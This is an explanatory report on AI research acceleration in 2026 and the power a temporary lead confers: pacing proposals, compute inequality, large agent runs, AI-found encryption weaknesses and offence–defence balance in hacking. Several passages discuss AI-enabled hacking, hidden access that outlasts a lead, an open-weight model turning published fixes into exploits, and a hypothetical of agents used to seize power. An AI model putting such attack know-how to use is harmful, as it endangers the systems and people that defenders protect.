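*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. In the spring it had judged that Mythos Preview had less than doubled the pace of progress. Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a recent leap by its Gemini models. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027.

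Outsiders can check little of this. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which suggests it thinks some of its methods are still secret. METR also found that much of the removed evidence could support more than one interpretation.

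METR published a chart of Anthropic models' scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, about twice the rate Epoch AI found for the whole industry, though the two scales may not match. dprkay suspects that scores jumped when Anthropic built Mythos, a large new model, and that progress was then moderately faster because Anthropic used Mythos internally for research.

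In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that does not depend on AIs doing research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. That would explain why each company sped up only once and by about the same amount, which would otherwise be odd.

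Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Todd wrote this soon after Mythos Preview, before most of the models of late 2026. The current evidence fits a speed-up of around twofold better than a twelvefold one, but it's unclear how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing research.

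#### Limited compute and slow experiments

The main objection to a much larger speed-up is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas and code. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes time and a great many chips. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before would have far more ideas than they could test.

Waiting for experiments can severely limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes all the other work ten times as fast. The project would then take 55% as long, so research would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, the speed would only double. For research to go twelve times as fast without quicker experiments, waiting would have to account for less than a twelfth of the project's original time.

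According to gw, outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a developer could use up a three-month lead on a single run. It could still improve its existing models through further training or test ideas on small models, but results from small models don't always hold at full size.

Limited compute may also slow AI progress. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent tenfold yearly growth partly to reinforcement learning, which could expand quickly because it started from a small share of computing budgets. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share and spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

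AI could loosen these limits. Better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with fewer chips, so AI that improves algorithms would ease the limit on compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz attributes a large part of the current acceleration to gains in efficiency, more than to growth in computing. AI could also choose experiments better, stop failing runs earlier and learn more from each result. People who expect three months to be worth years of progress and people who expect them to be worth perhaps six months disagree mainly about how far AI can loosen these limits.

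If compute is the main limit, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, not simply to whoever has the newest model. A university with an open-weight model equal to the leader's would still lack the chips to run the leader's experiments.

### Proposals to wait before new models build their successors

In late 2026 some of the companies involved proposed slowing this process down. Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without human help. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Congress would consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly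 more capable model could help improve future ones.

Pachocki proposed limiting the models themselves. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss, among other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Lorica explains two of these drawbacks. Companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. A company could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

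How much a wait affected a lead would depend on who had to wait. The leading American companies are about two months apart, so if only the leader waited 60 to 90 days, its closest rival could have an equally good model doing research by the end of the wait. The leader would then lose most of the benefit of being first, which is one reason a company might want a law that binds its competitors too. Amodei calls even the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run "very substantial" in such a close race.

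If every company had to wait, the leader would still finish its wait first and keep its place, but research would speed up more slowly, so each month of its lead would be worth less. The effect could be large. OpenAI and Anthropic were recently releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so a 90-day wait for each one would leave them doing research with models about two releases old. The actual effect would be smaller, because the proposal covers only significantly more capable models. Anthropic's 14 days are only about a ninth of the average open-weight lag and would have much less effect.

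An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models. If they kept their current pace while American companies slowed, the public's lag would shrink, though perhaps not by much, because developers that depend on copying the leaders would have less to copy.

The waiting rules would stop a company from using a new model to build a better one, but not from using it to break into networks or plan a takeover. They also wouldn't give the public access any sooner. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but its own researchers can start using one after two weeks.

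## The same model with unequal computing power

Even if the public got every new model on the day its developer did, the developer could run far more copies of it, for longer and on more problems. Each copy occupies chips for as long as it works, so what people get out of a model depends on how much inference compute they can afford. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* summarises how Matthew Sharp and colleagues divide inequality in AI agents (copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves) into availability, quality and quantity. Release delays and capability gaps affect availability and quality, but quantity depends on computing power, which people don't get by downloading a model's weights.

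### Two large agent runs

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows what a very large amount of inference compute can do. The problem, open for about 90 years, is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved it in less than a week.

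On September 1 OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It put groups of agents to work on all the open ones, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas from each group with the rest. Within 88 hours of the first agents starting, a group of about 10,000 had found a flow that breaks down, and one agent doing all the same work at the same pace would have needed a century.

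It is hard to tell how much of this success came from computing power, because OpenAI's model was also better than anything the public had, and the company switched to an improved version during the run. OpenAI also didn't report a run with fewer agents, so 1,000 might have been enough.

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI recognises that they were first to solve one version of the Euler problem. It denies seeing their work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Willison suggests that just knowing a solution exists could now prompt someone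 to spend millions of dollars trying to find it first. Someone with enough computing power could therefore wait for others to discover which problems are solvable, then overtake them.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes was much smaller. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases, or a little over two years of work for one agent. They found an unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that others dispute this account. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, considers the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen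 team had shared with Claude, and suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and finding out will take laboratory work as well as computing.

Agents may also need a lot of computing power to run the software they use. When Anthropic had Claude design proteins that latch onto chosen targets, it gave the models up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips over two days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That is about 260 chips running nonstop. Claude used them to run existing open-source design programs, which anyone can download, but few people have that many chips.

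### What a similar run would cost an ordinary user

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. The public can't buy the model they used, but OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so the same number of tokens would cost $6.5 million. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million, which would lower the total to $5.2 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the real cost in the "millions of dollars".

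These estimates could be too low for two reasons. First, they leave out the cost of the text the agents read. OpenAI lists a price of $1 per million tokens for text that Astra has recently processed, so if the agents reread 50 tokens for every one they wrote, the bill would double. Second, the estimates assume that the customer already knows which problem to work on. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried, which Willison prices at $15 million.

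The $6.5 million estimate works out at about $7.40 an hour for each agent. A second estimate comes from a programmer's bill for 100 coding agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that they cost their owner, Steinberger, about $13,000 each in a month, or $3,000 at an optimised rate. If they ran nonstop, each agent cost about $17.80 an hour, or $4.10 at the optimised rate. The table applies both estimates to all three runs.

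| Run | Hours of agent work | Cost at $7.40 an hour | Range from Steinberger's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations (100 agents, 50 hours) | 5,000 | $37,000 | $21,000–$89,000 |
| Enzyme search (950 agents, 21 hours) | 20,000 | $150,000 | $82,000–$360,000 |
| Navier–Stokes (10,000 agents, 88 hours) | 880,000 | $6.5 million | $3.6–15.7 million |

The Euler and enzyme costs are rougher estimates, because they assume those agents wrote as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents and cost the same per token. Even so, a university department could probably pay for a run the size of the Euler one, and a large research grant could cover the enzyme search. Very few organisations outside big companies and governments could spend $6.5 million on four days of work that might fail.

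An individual could not compete. Someone who spent $200 a month on tokens could run one agent for about 27 hours a month, and would need about 2,700 years to pay for the Navier–Stokes run at today's prices. Most people can't afford even $200 a month. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a United Nations guideline that a digital service should cost no more than 2% of average national income per person. OpenAI's $200 subscription exceeds that limit in every country, and its $20 subscription is within it in only a few rich ones. Subscribers may get more computing than they pay for, because companies partly subsidise heavy users.

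People inside the leading companies use far more computing power in their ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

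### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent much of their capacity to others, so the table shows how much the leading developers used, rather than owned, in December 2025. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and give capacity as the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

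| Developer | Estimated capacity in H100s | 90% confidence interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nearly all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company |
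| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The remaining capacity ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems like the one that chooses what people see on Instagram. So the frontier developers don't have a monopoly on computing power, though other large companies own much of the rest.

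The leaders' share is growing. By late 2026 Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing, about four times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI found that the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide was growing more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year. In a simple illustration from its May article, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's capacity and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

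That growth may not last. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing at this pace unless AI transforms the economy. If that growth slowed, the leading developers could keep expanding quickly only by taking computing capacity from everyone else.

At $7.40 an hour, Anthropic's annual spending would pay for about 620,000 agents working nonstop. The company also has to train models and serve customers, so it couldn't put them all on one project. But 1% of its spending would pay for about 6,000 agents all year.

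The Chinese companies behind most of the best open-weight models appear to have less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. One data centre is weak evidence about a whole country, and Chinese companies can rent computing abroad. Publishing a model also lets others run it on American chips.

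### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why cheaper AI can spread an ability widely and still leave the biggest spenders ahead. They start from a simple relationship. A developer's money buys some number of operations, and those operations produce some level of performance:

performance = A(H(money))

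H is the computation that a given sum buys, and A is the performance that a given amount of computation produces. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. This has two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, including for those who spend the most.

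The largest investors therefore tend to reach each new ability first, even as their older abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues wrote about training, but the same reasoning applies to inference. If the price of a given result falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found on benchmarks, a $6.5 million run would cost $500,000 next year. Many more groups could afford it, but OpenAI could do 13 such runs for the original price, or 39 if it also tripled its budget.

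According to the paper, the leaders' advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling, and grows when the leaders increase their spending faster than others, keep their discoveries secret, or use early success to win customers and money.

Evidence since 2023 supports much of this. Gundlach and Fogelson confirmed mathematically that followers eventually catch up on measures that have a maximum. The gap in spending has widened as Pilz and colleagues expected, and commercial success has helped pay for the higher spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the company then signed large deals for more computing power.

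Pilz and colleagues also pointed out that a leader who publishes a model's weights spares others the cost of training. In 2023 that removed most of the expense of getting a good answer, because models answered almost at once. Now that people set thousands of agents to work for days, the cost of running the model can be the larger barrier. A group that downloads a free model still needs $6.5 million, or perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars if the model is much cheaper to run, to use it as OpenAI used its own.

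### Where extra computation stops helping

Fogelson and colleagues consider two users with equally trained models but inference budgets that grow at different rates. On benchmarks, performance usually improves steadily over a wide range of spending on a single task and then levels off.

One example is letting a model try a problem many times and checking each answer. If k is the number of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds often fits this formula, where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the test:

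log(chance of success) = a × k^b

Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt and b is −0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show the shape of the curve:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% |

Going from one attempt to 100 greatly raises the chance of success, but going from 100 to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computing power and adds only 19 percentage points. Fogelson and colleagues cite similar results from board games, where a program's playing strength eventually stops rising with more computing time. Extra inference has also brought sharply diminishing returns so far on METR's measure of task length.

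So a small user who can make 100 attempts is nearly as likely to solve one particular problem as a larger user who can make 10,000. But the larger user could instead make 100 attempts at each of 100 problems and expect to solve about 79. The small user could make only one attempt at each and would expect to solve about 10.

Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much someone gains by using a growing budget to do more tasks, because that depends on what the tasks are worth. A company that has already solved its 100 most valuable problems gains less from solving the next 100. For other purposes, the returns may fall slowly or not at all. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages gets new information from each additional person it watches.

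The formula also holds only if somebody can recognise a correct answer. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so 10,000 agents can produce thousands of failures without doing any harm. GPT-6 Astra took only 17 hours to turn the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. Nobody can test 10,000 plans for winning an election in the same way, so extra agents would help less with elections.

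More agents can also save time, even when they don't produce a better answer. If a job divides easily into parts, 10,000 agents can finish in an hour what would take one agent more than a year. The benefit is smaller when each step depends on the one before. For a group with a lead of only a few months, speed may matter more than cost.

### Whether many small users could match one large one

One reply is that millions of users together have a great deal of computing power. If 325,000 people each gave $20, they could pay for a run as large as the Navier–Stokes one. At $20 a month, ChatGPT's more than 50 million paying subscribers would together spend at least $12 billion a year. That is less than a third of Anthropic's annual spending on computing, but far more than a single project would need.

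Many tasks also need only one good answer. Nobody has to repeat the Navier–Stokes run, because OpenAI published the proof. If one volunteer finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix benefits. In some areas, the public can therefore get by with much less computing power than its opponents, provided that whoever finds an answer shares it.

Computing power is harder to direct at one goal when it is spread across many people than when one company controls it. OpenAI started its agents on the same day it heard the rumours, and could move them to Navier–Stokes as soon as that problem looked promising. In August, when security rules restricted work with Astra, OpenAI's researchers shifted most of the freed computing power to other models within a week. 325,000 people would first have to agree on a goal and collect the money, and most of them would want to keep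 using their AI for their own work.

The technical side of cooperation may be easier. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, but that was only about three per agent per hour, so agents on different people's computers could probably communicate at that rate over the internet. AI could also help people divide up the work. Trust is a bigger problem. Volunteers working on a proof can use a computer to reject false contributions, but people organising against a government have no such way to check what others contribute, and the police could add their own agents to the group.

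Volunteers also need somewhere to run their agents. A home computer can't run a model near the frontier, so most people would have to rent servers, and five companies own most of the world's capacity. A government could order a cloud company to stop running a model, even one that anyone can download for free. Even without such an order, if millions of people suddenly needed more computing in a crisis, many would be unable to rent it. Demand for computing already exceeded supply in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May.

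OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable because they rent nearly all their computing power. Amazon and Google provide most of Anthropic's, and Anthropic also rents a data centre from its competitor SpaceXAI. If the head of either company tried to use its agents to seize power, a cloud provider could shut the agents down, provided it found out in time and was willing to act. Google and SpaceXAI have frontier models and own large data centres, so outsiders could not stop them as easily. A government could order any of these providers to cut off its opponents while keeping its own access.

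## What a temporary lead can be used for in attack and defence

A lead of a few months is most dangerous if its holder can use it to take something that others can't get back by catching up. Suppose a group has the best AI for hacking in spring and everyone else has it by autumn. By then the group is no better than its rivals at breaking into new systems, but it still has all the data it copied from others over the summer.

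### Gains that outlast a lead

Some of what a leader could get from a few months of superior hacking would fade once others caught up, and some would not:

| What the leader gains | What happens when others catch up |
|---|---|
| Skill at breaking into well-defended systems | It counts for less as defenders use similar AI to find and fix flaws |
| Knowledge of a flaw nobody else has found | It becomes worthless once users install a fix |
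| Hidden access, such as an extra account or altered software | It lasts until the owner finds it, though better AI may help the owner look |
| Stolen money | The thief keeps it unless the authorities recover it |
| Stolen secrets | The thief knows them for good, though they grow less useful with age |

Hidden access is easy to underestimate because fixing a flaw stops new intruders from using it but doesn't remove someone who already got in and left another way back. The owner has to search for that access separately and may see no reason to do so.

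A short lead can expose many years of secrets. A spy agency can copy encrypted messages that it can't read and store them until it can. The NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, warned in December that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose. If one of them could break the encryption for a month, it could read messages it had stored over many years. Better encryption afterwards would protect only new messages.

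A group that knew its opponents' plans, passwords and private lives could keep using that knowledge long after others had similar AI, though this would not amount to ruling them.

### The encryption findings of late 2026

The clearest recent example of a lead that could produce lasting gains comes from encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks among the things encryption protects. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, but nobody has built one yet. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics, and organisations expected to have years to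 adopt them.

AI has put that schedule in doubt. In July, Anthropic's Claude found weaknesses in a proposed quantum-resistant scheme and in simplified versions of AES, a common cipher. *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (OECD, 2026) reports that the findings compromised no system in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks with the government began that summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind code-breaking.

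In the autumn, unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found a more serious weakness, in a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic discovered it in October and OpenAI largely replicated the finding in November. Elliptic curve cryptography protects web browsing, banking and cryptocurrencies.

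On December 2 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. It urged operators of classified systems to move to post-quantum standards faster. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the US government promptly. The New York Times dates Anthropic's discovery to October, 32 to 62 days before the NSA's announcement.

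Nobody has announced a working break of any encryption in use. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, knew of no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But VandeHei reports that the companies think they plausibly could crack it if they used enough computing power.

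Outsiders can't tell how close that is. Some of the New York Times's sources said the attack wasn't theoretical and didn't need a quantum computer, but one said it seemed to affect only a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian collected other accounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). There, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier passes on a source's claim that a very widely used curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken if any attack on it works faster than it should, even if the attack would still take far too long to be practical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

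### What the companies and the government kept back

The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected systems. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. NIST didn't name any algorithms either. Some outsiders knew more. Soghoian writes that the head of the internet company Cloudflare acknowledged receiving a briefing. As far as Soghoian understands, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

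Withholding the method makes it harder for criminals and foreign governments to copy the attack. Ordinary organisations can still protect themselves because the post-quantum standards are public. A small company can adopt them without advanced AI or knowledge of the flaw. But it can't tell which of its systems to replace first, and Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the change and cause outages.

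Anthropic and OpenAI do know, and they now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now. They will move their most critical systems sooner.

Some equipment can't switch to new cryptography. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new built-in software, so that only the manufacturer can change it. The NSA warns that these signature algorithms may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, and that some owners may have to replace the hardware. An attacker who could forge a signature could install altered software and keep control of the device. If a device can't be updated, this danger lasts as long as it stays in use.

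### The NSA's part, and its own account

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important code-breaking results first.

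The NSA has disputed claims that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement in which the agency denied "slowing down advances in technology" and said it was working with the companies to defend against the threat while advancing research. One official told the New York Times that the NSA did not think it had the legal power to impose binding restrictions.

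These accounts are partly compatible, because a company can stop work after an informal request while the agency that made the request still believes it is helping research overall. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has publicly accepted that the government should decide how such work is done and who sees it.

A first look would matter because the NSA both protects American systems and reads other people's messages, and these jobs can conflict. A weakness in encryption that endangers American systems can also help the agency read messages. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian argues that the process leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

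A similar dispute arose in 2014, when Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious bug in common encryption software, and had used it. The NSA denied this. Nobody outside the agency can settle whether it knew about the 2026 weaknesses before the companies did.

For weeks, a few people in two companies and the US government knew of a weakness that the rest of the world didn't. There is no evidence that any of them misused it, but if they had, nobody would have learned of it from a newer public model. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a weakness would gain most from partnering with an intelligence agency that had an archive of stored messages, since an AI company that learned how to read old traffic would probably have little of it.

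### How long such a secret could last

OpenAI had a similar result no more than 60 days after Anthropic, which fits the gap of about two months between the leading closed developers. The task may have been easier for OpenAI if it had heard that there was something to find. Every capable government now has that advantage, having learned from the December warnings that a weakness exists.

China is the main concern. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If China matched Anthropic's discovery 90 days later, it would do so between December 30 and January 29, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems. It would probably take longer, because the 90-day figure compares released models, whereas Anthropic used an unreleased one, and the search may have needed more computing power than Chinese companies can spare.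 But American officials think China could compensate by putting enormous computing resources into the problem. They worry that it could then read encrypted data it has stolen over roughly the past 15 years.

China could also steal the result rather than search for it. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

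Criminals are further from being able to carry out such attacks. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the attacks would "continue to be the domain of national security". If he is right, the delay in this case is much longer between governments and everyone else than between one government and another.

### When a weaker defender can hold off a stronger attacker

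The offence–defence balance is whether a technology makes attack or defence easier. A follower can be safe from a leader with much better AI if the balance favours defence, but may be unable to keep out a leader who is only slightly ahead if it favours attack.

Encryption has long been the best example of a technology that favours the weak. Each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds almost no work for the user. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An ordinary phone can encrypt a message with such a key in an instant, while a machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about 11 million years to try them all.

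This protection depends on there being no mathematical shortcut. If someone found one that cut the search to the equivalent of a 64-digit key, the same machine would finish in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. This example is invented and doesn't describe what the companies found. Because such shortcuts come from mathematics, AI that is good at mathematics could matter more here than AI that is good at ordinary hacking. If a shortcut is found, a longer key or a different method can restore near-perfect protection for anyone who switches in time.

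Ordinary software is less favourable to defenders, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose that an attacker's AI finds 90% of the flaws in a system, and that finding one is enough to get in. If each side's successes are independent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw is:

| Share of flaws the defender has fixed | System with 10 flaws | System with 100 flaws |
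|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 37% | 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9% |

In this model, fixing flaws thoroughly protects a defender more than facing an attacker with weak AI does. In the system with 100 flaws, if the defender has fixed 99% of them, an attacker whose AI finds 90% of flaws has a 60% chance of getting in. That chance would fall to 39% if the AI found only 50% of flaws, and to 9% if it still found 90% but the defender had fixed 99.9%.

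A defender with an older AI can sometimes be this thorough, because it can read all of its own source code, search for years before an attack, and remove whole features that it doesn't need. But the model is too favourable to defenders in one respect. The flaws that an older AI misses are often the hard ones, which a newer AI is better at finding. A defender might therefore fix every flaw its own AI could find and still be open to an attacker whose AI is a generation ahead.

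Getting in is also only the start of most attacks. An attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network takes 32 steps. If attacks on a real network took as many steps and had a 5% chance of being detected at each one, only about 19% would finish undetected. At 2% per step, 52% would. A better model might take fewer steps or be harder to detect, but a defender with good alarms and someone to answer them doesn't need to match its skill. Backups that an intruder can't reach also help, because they limit what the intruder can destroy.

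### How short lags arm attackers too

When open-weight models catch up quickly, criminals get them on the same day as everyone else. In June the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that new models were "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", according to the German broadcaster DW.

An experiment from October shows that an attacker may need few resources. Mozilla publishes some security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code before users receive the update containing them. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 per release. The victim had to click only once.

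GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but that hardly mattered because the fix showed where the flaw was, so the attacker didn't have to find it. A defender with the newest AI can find more flaws than anyone else, but every fix it publishes also gives people with older AI a hint they can use against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

In this situation, users' safety depends on how quickly they get the update. Suppose an attacker needs one day to turn a published fix into an attack, and users wait two weeks for the update. Users are exposed for 13 days, even if nobody outside the browser's maker could have found the flaw without seeing the fix. The maker could shorten that period by shipping updates faster, or by keeping the fix private until the update is ready.

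The six attacks would have cost about $6,000 in total, which a small criminal gang could afford, so lack of money no longer keeps many attackers out. A real attack would also need a way to get victims to the harmful page, and might meet other defences.

### The defenders' head start

The case for giving a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is that they can fix dangerous flaws before attackers have a similar model.

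On August 27 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about this period, which they called the "defenders' window". beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes Axios's summary that organisations had only months to prepare and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years. The day after the letter appeared, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

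A head start protects people only if maintainers, who look after a program's code, can keep up with the flaws that AI finds. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws at the start of a five-month head start, and maintainers can fix 100 a month. When attackers get similar AI, 500 of the flaws will still be open. If the defenders' AI also finds 200 more flaws each month, 1,500 will be open by then.

Maintainers can reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws first, since some of the others may hardly matter. But a fix protects only the people who install it.

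After a flaw is reported, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and get it to users. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers for all of this. AI can help with each step, but a maintainer who accepts its changes without checking them risks adding new flaws.

The length of a head start is therefore a poor measure of the protection it gives. Glasswing's partners had 143 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 were released. If they found a flaw in the first week and users fixed it within a month, it was gone before most criminals could look for it. But users were no safer if the report was still in a maintainer's inbox by the release, and a thief could also steal the report.

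### Wide access against restriction

One argument for wide access is that selected partners can check the most important shared software, but not every hospital's network or every small company's website. The people responsible for those systems know them best and need tools good enough to test them. In the August letter, even companies that restrict their own models called for wider "access to defensive capabilities for other defenders" (as DW reports), though several of them would profit from selling that access.

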